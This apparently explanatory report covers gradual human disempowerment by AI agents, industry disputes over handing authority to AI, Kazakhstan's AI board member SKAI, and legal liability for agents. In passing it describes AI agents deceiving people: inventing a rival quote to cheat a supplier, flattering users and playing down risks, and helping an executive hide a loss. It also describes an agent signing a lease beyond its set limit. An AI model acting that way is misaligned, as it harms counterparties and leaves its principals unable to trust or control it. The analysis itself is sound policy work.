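The weakest step in this argument is from people doing little of the work to people having no control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the companies. If agents earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. Even if agents were paid, competition from newly built copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

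Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and capital 40%, and the richest tenth of people receive 30% of the wages and 80% of the capital income, which gives them half of all income. If wages disappear and all income goes to capital, their share rises to 80%. People still receive all the income, but most of them are much poorer than the owners of capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore considers power in the hands of a few people, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as a world where AI follows its instructions and everyone loses control anyway. The ratio is a guess made after a couple of days' work on the paper, so it should not carry much weight.

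Another objection is that it is unclear how the people at the top would lose control. A president or the head of an AI company could ask a truthful AI system whether the present course would end in disaster, and there are few enough such leaders that they could probably agree to stop. A slow process also gives people time to understand it and respond. Handing over decisions might even be good if the AI systems shared people's aims and made better choices than people.

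Defenders of the argument reply that leaders already have less freedom than this objection assumes. A chief executive who slows the company down to protect human control may lose her job to one who doesn't. A model could also be "aligned" in the sense of doing what its developer and user want today, yet still help them towards a future that neither would choose. Shareholders may struggle to exercise control through their votes, since many already leave voting to fund managers. If a fund manager then delegates the voting to an AI agent, the agent has most of the real authority over votes that formally remain the shareholder's.

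An owner can give a loyal AI agent standing orders. A pension fund could tell its agent to vote against any change that would make directors harder to replace. This would protect the fund's control without requiring anyone there to read every proposal. The order works only if the agent stays loyal and the fund gives it while the fund's votes can still affect the outcome.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes one way people might lose control over economic decisions because they don't bother to protect it. Most people could come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and the providers selling those systems would grow fastest. Careful investors would keep their shares but become a shrinking minority. The paper calls this scenario more convincing than its author expected, but less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

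Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. In their account, every change makes the next one worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse the trend. They may even react before the technology arrives, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. Jedlička calls a social upheaval set off by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

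Some resistance already exists. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills and still let an agent manage their pensions. To prevent control from becoming concentrated, they would have to oppose delegating economic decisions to agents.

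### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether humans should hand authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use if statistics show they are safer.

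The comparison with self-driving cars is much weaker for strategic decisions. Cars make millions of similar trips, and accidents are easy to recognise. Decisions such as whether to enter a new country's market are so rare, and their results so hard to score, that they may never produce statistics good enough to make refusing to delegate them irrational.

Others in the industry expect a handover without welcoming it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who sees no alternative once superintelligence exists and considers rule by a benevolent AI better than everyone dying. Dean Ball calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture, he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects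 “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Expecting a handover can help bring it about, because people who think they have already lost control are less likely to defend it.

Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro reports that Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that autonomous systems could make decisions that people no longer understand or control. Critics of the view Mills describes fear that each sensible-looking transfer of control makes the next harder to refuse.

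Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes AI governing society, but distinguishes this from AI completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He argued that an autocrat, like an AI, might decide faster than a parliament, but that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He thinks more autonomy on tasks could save many lives, but that society may need to slow some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. Claude already wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

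The Straits Times also notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit the distinction reasonably well. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which can mean tasks such as driving. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. But in a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility, perhaps based on human values, but it is much closer to governing than to driving.

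Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, because all these companies sell agents that take over more and more work. Lovely (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines. On this view, automating work is itself a political decision, and Amodei cannot exclude it from the democratic process he defends.

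Strategic economic decisions fall between Amodei's two categories. If the retailer tells an agent to find five shops in a named city at a fixed maximum rent, the agent is completing a task. If it tells the agent to run the international business, the agent also decides what to aim for, and its choices affect thousands of employees. Many separate tasks can also add up to something like government. Approving one loan is a task, but if agents decide nearly all loan applications, they determine which businesses in the country can grow.

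### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for comment on 14 September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

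Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that Microsoft would accept less than the maximum capability in return for control. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the aim as AI for particular problems, within limits, rather than an unlimited and highly autonomous system. Suleyman nevertheless took Amodei's side against the slogans in November, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

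The code could become an example of a different approach, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it. A revised version is due to guide models from 2027, and customers will then find out how much capability they give up by using these models. If a model that follows the code finishes 90% of the retailer's tasks and a competitor's finishes 95%, many companies may buy the competitor's, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

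Putting human control first makes it easier for people to take decisions back from AI agents, but does much less to stop one leader from accumulating power. An agent that always obeys the chief executive is under human control even when it helps her hide a loss. If she tells the retailer's agent to continue and the finance director tells it to stop, the agent needs a rule for whose order to follow.

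## Legal authority and liability

Company law already determines who has authority among shareholders, directors and managers. An AI agent has no legal position of its own in this structure, because in almost every country it cannot hold office, own property or owe money. Courts therefore try to attribute its decisions to a person or a company.

### Who may be a director

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only one human director, so other companies can fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015, but ten years later the government had still not brought it into force.

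Even the looser British rule bars an AI agent from being a director, because a director that isn't human must be a legal person, such as a company. The retailer could instead give a board seat to a subsidiary that always voted as an agent recommended. The agent would then have authority over that seat in practice, but the subsidiary would need a human director of its own, who would have to answer for its votes.

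The Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone in Kazakhstan with its own commercial law, accepts legal entities as directors, according to Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Since 2021, Wyoming has let one type of company leave some of its management to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary American law would let a founder set up a company, bind it to follow a program and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

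### The AI on Kazakhstan's board

The best-known test of these rules is SKAI, the AI board member of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund controls much of the country's oil, uranium, rail and electricity industries. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025.

SKAI is based on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund called SKAI an independent member, but it is not independent in the usual sense, because its documents and hardware both come from the organisation it oversees. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* includes SKAI among the fund's eight board members but not among its four independent directors.

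At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025). Calculating that figure does not require AI. The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items", but the government's account of the meeting gives no vote count.

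SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. It sat on neither the audit committee nor the committee for nominations and pay. The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote matters only if the seven human members split four to three. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government can remove any member early. SKAI therefore probably has very little real authority, despite its formal authority.

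Its formal authority is also in doubt. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. In reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund said that a special law on the fund lets the government elect its board. Unicase Law Firm points out that this law establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law.

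The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot, which SKAI cannot sign. If an employee signs for it, a court might decide that SKAI has delegated its vote, which Kazakh law forbids. Unicase advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in. The government is unlikely to challenge its own appointment, but a human director who voted against a decision could challenge it in court.

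The state railway, which the fund owns, gave SKAI a more modest title in a 2026 draft prospectus for investors in Hong Kong. The section on the fund, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, lists SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". That wording may reassure investors, but the company law has no exception for pilot arrangements.

The pilot's future is now uncertain. On 11 November 2026 the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the president appointed a successor on 1 December and ordered reform proposals within a month. No public information connects SKAI with the alleged offence. But the fund had presented SKAI as a way to make governance more transparent, and a board member that reads only the documents it receives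 cannot easily discover what managers leave out.

### Earlier appointments

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL was legally only an observer, but the partners agreed not to make any investment it had not endorsed. This gave it something close to a veto, which is more real authority than SKAI appears to have.

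NetDragon, a Chinese games company, made a virtual executive called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022. The company said Tang Yu sped up processes, supplied data and supported daily decisions, which suggests that it was a set of office tools given an executive's title. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi was more careful and appointed its system, Aiden Insight, as a board observer. Aiden analyses discussions as they happen but has no vote.

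Skyfall planned to give its agents control of a company's pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations, and to leave people only legal duties such as signing documents and filing taxes (PYMNTS, *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, 2026). In practice, a human owner also kept the strategic decisions.

### What directors may delegate

A board can delegate a great deal of work but remains responsible for supervising it. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified three directors who had failed to supervise the people below them. In Delaware, directors can be personally liable if they make no honest attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. A retailer's board that let an agent order stock for 500 shops would need regular reports on the agent's mistakes, and would need to act if it learned that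 reviewers could read only a fifth of the agent's decisions.

Some decisions have to stay with the board. Delaware law requires the directors themselves to approve a merger agreement. British directors must exercise independent judgement, so they can take an agent's advice but cannot agree in advance to follow it.

Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. An AI agent is none of these, so it is safer for the finance director to check the agent's analysis and present it as her own report. The board can then question her about it, and she has a reason to read it carefully.

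### An acquisition that goes wrong

Suppose the retailer's agent recommends buying a foreign clothing chain for £40 million. The agent's summary of the leases omits a clause that lets landlords raise the rent by half if the chain is sold. The retailer buys the chain, the landlords raise the rent, and two years later the retailer sells the chain for £10 million, a loss of £30 million.

Directors are not liable just because a purchase fails. Under Delaware's business judgement rule, courts presume that directors were informed, honest and trying to serve the company. Anyone suing over a lack of care has to show gross negligence. English courts apply a stricter test of reasonable care but are also reluctant to second-guess an honest commercial decision.

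How the board reached its decision matters most. If the directors had a lawyer read the largest leases, asked the agent for the case against buying and recorded why they went ahead, they would probably be safe from liability even if everyone missed the clause. If they approved the deal in 20 minutes based on a two-page summary, they would be at serious risk of liability. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement.

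A claim against careless directors must also show that care would have made a difference. If a lawyer would have found the clause and the board would then have decided not to buy the chain, the directors could owe the full £30 million. But if the chain failed because of a recession that nobody expected, they might owe nothing, since careful directors would have bought it too.

Careless directors often pay no damages themselves. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt its directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause. British law voids such exemptions, but companies can buy insurance for their directors.

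### Faulted for not using AI

Directors might one day be faulted for not using an AI agent. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that the law has made allowances for part-time directors who know only what managers tell them. If AI lets directors examine the company's data directly, those allowances become harder to justify, and courts and investors may begin to ask what a board could have known with the tools available. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells such tools, but the argument has a respectable precedent.

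In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent on average. The rule for when a review pays for itself works the same way.

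Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chain's leases contain a £30 million problem that the lawyers will miss, and an AI search would find it half the time. The search would prevent an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × £30 million = £150,000. If the search costs £20,000, skipping it is careless under the formula.

Carelessness in this sense still falls well short of gross negligence, so a Delaware board that skipped the search would probably avoid liability today. Nearly half of American public companies have not formally enabled AI for board work, so it is hard to call a board's failure to use it extreme. The risk of liability will grow as more boards adopt AI.

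Using AI also creates evidence. If the agent lists 200 risks and the 140th ruins the deal, the company has a written record of a warning that its directors ignored. After the failure, a shareholder could also give the old board papers to a newer model and ask what the directors missed. A court should treat the answer cautiously, because someone who knows the outcome can easily steer the model towards it. Jørgensen suggests this kind of exposure could discourage people from becoming directors.

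### When an agent harms someone outside the company

A contract made by an AI agent usually binds the company using the agent. Nearly every American state has a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. If a retailer tells its agent not to accept a rent above £1 million a year and the agent signs a lease at £1.2 million, the retailer probably has to pay the full rent unless the landlord knew about the limit.

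The law on mistaken contracts is harder to apply to AI agents. In 2017 a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the deals, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but nobody writes a language model's negotiating tactics line by line, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge would settle the case.

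Suppose instead that the retailer's agent invents a rival quote of £20 a coat, and a supplier who could have got £24 elsewhere sells the retailer 10,000 coats at £20, losing £40,000. Fraud would be difficult to prove, because it normally requires a person who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. But under English law the supplier can also claim for misrepresentation, and the retailer then has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the quote. A log showing that the agent made up the quote would defeat that defence.

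Companies have so far had little success avoiding liability by blaming their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

### Provider, company or employee

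Whether the provider shares liability depends partly on whether an agent is a product or a service. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American law holds sellers liable for harm from a defective product even if they took reasonable care, whereas someone harmed by a service must show that the provider did not. Software has features of both, and agents resemble services more as they become more autonomous.

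Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and courts could extend this liability to organisations that deploy AI agents. A deploying organisation can also be at fault itself for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it, which Gabison and Xian compare to negligent hiring and supervision of staff. The comparison with employees is imperfect, because a legal agent has to agree to act for its principal and a language model cannot meaningfully agree to anything. Some scholars therefore prefer to treat an AI agent's failures as product defects.

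An individual employee is liable mainly for their own conduct, so a buyer who tells an agent to invent quotes is responsible for the lie. If the buyer asks only for the lowest price and the agent invents quotes to get it, the company is still responsible, but the buyer may not be.

Chains of agents make fault much harder to prove. Suppose five companies each supply one of the agents that find, read, translate and summarise the retailer's leases, and one agent omits the clause about rent increases. If the records don't show which agent failed, each supplier has a 20% chance of being responsible. A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the retailer could lose against all five even though one of them was responsible. Stocker and Lehr add that users may not know which outside models and data their agents depend on, so the retailer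 may not know whom to sue.

An outsider can avoid much of this difficulty by suing the retailer, which is liable for the whole chain. The retailer then bears the loss, and many providers' contracts limit its claims against them to roughly the fees it has paid. Gabison and Xian point out that if liability falls solely on the agent coordinating the others, nobody has a reason to improve the agents below it. Before connecting suppliers' agents, the retailer could require each supplier to keep logs and accept a share of any loss.

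### Laws and cases since 2025

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence, as Air Canada did, that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that others share the blame. The law therefore helps little with the five lease agents, where it is hard to show whose agent was at fault.

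Courts have also begun to let claims against providers proceed. Workday's software screens job candidates for employers, and applicants are suing the company for discrimination. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether Workday had discriminated.

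The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective. People can claim compensation under the rules for injury, damaged property and lost data, but businesses cannot claim for bad deals, so the retailer could not use them to recover its £30 million. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

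US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Strict liability would make a company pay for the harm its agent causes, whether or not anyone was careless. Suppose a safety check costs £50,000 a year and prevents £200,000 of harm to outsiders, who can prove fault only a fifth of the time. The check saves the company about £40,000 in damages under a negligence rule, which is less than it costs, but £200,000 under strict liability, so the company runs it only under strict liability. However, strict liability might also lead companies to avoid useful agents whose benefits go mostly to other people.

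Strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it cannot pay for. A firm with £500,000 in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing £5 million of harm can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is £5,000 a year. Compulsory insurance against the full harm would cost it at least £50,000 a year, and insurers could charge less to firms that use their agents safely. But if 1,000 such firms used the same model and the same insurer, that insurer might face £5 billion of claims at once. Insurers are already wary, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

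Registration would give each agent an identity linked to a responsible company. A supplier who received a false quote could then find out whose agent had sent it. But a register would not settle who pays for any losses, and people running open models on their own computers could ignore it.

The most radical proposal is to give agents limited legal personality, so they could own assets, make contracts and be sued in their own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea.

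Critics fear that companies would use agents with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. If an agent with £100,000 caused £5 million of harm, its victims would recover only 2% of their losses. The danger is real, but a company can already do much the same by running the agent from a subsidiary with £100,000 in the bank. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for legal personality on the different ground that AI systems with property and contracts would have something to lose by breaking the rules. Their property would serve as the bond that present agents cannot post, but only if they cared about keeping it.

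Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood between 2022 and 2024. An Ohio bill from September 2025 would do the same. It would also forbid AI systems to own property or serve as company directors, officers or managers, and would hold the people who own or use them responsible for any harm. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless it passes first. Its ban on AI officers would go further than Delaware law, which requires only directors to be natural persons.
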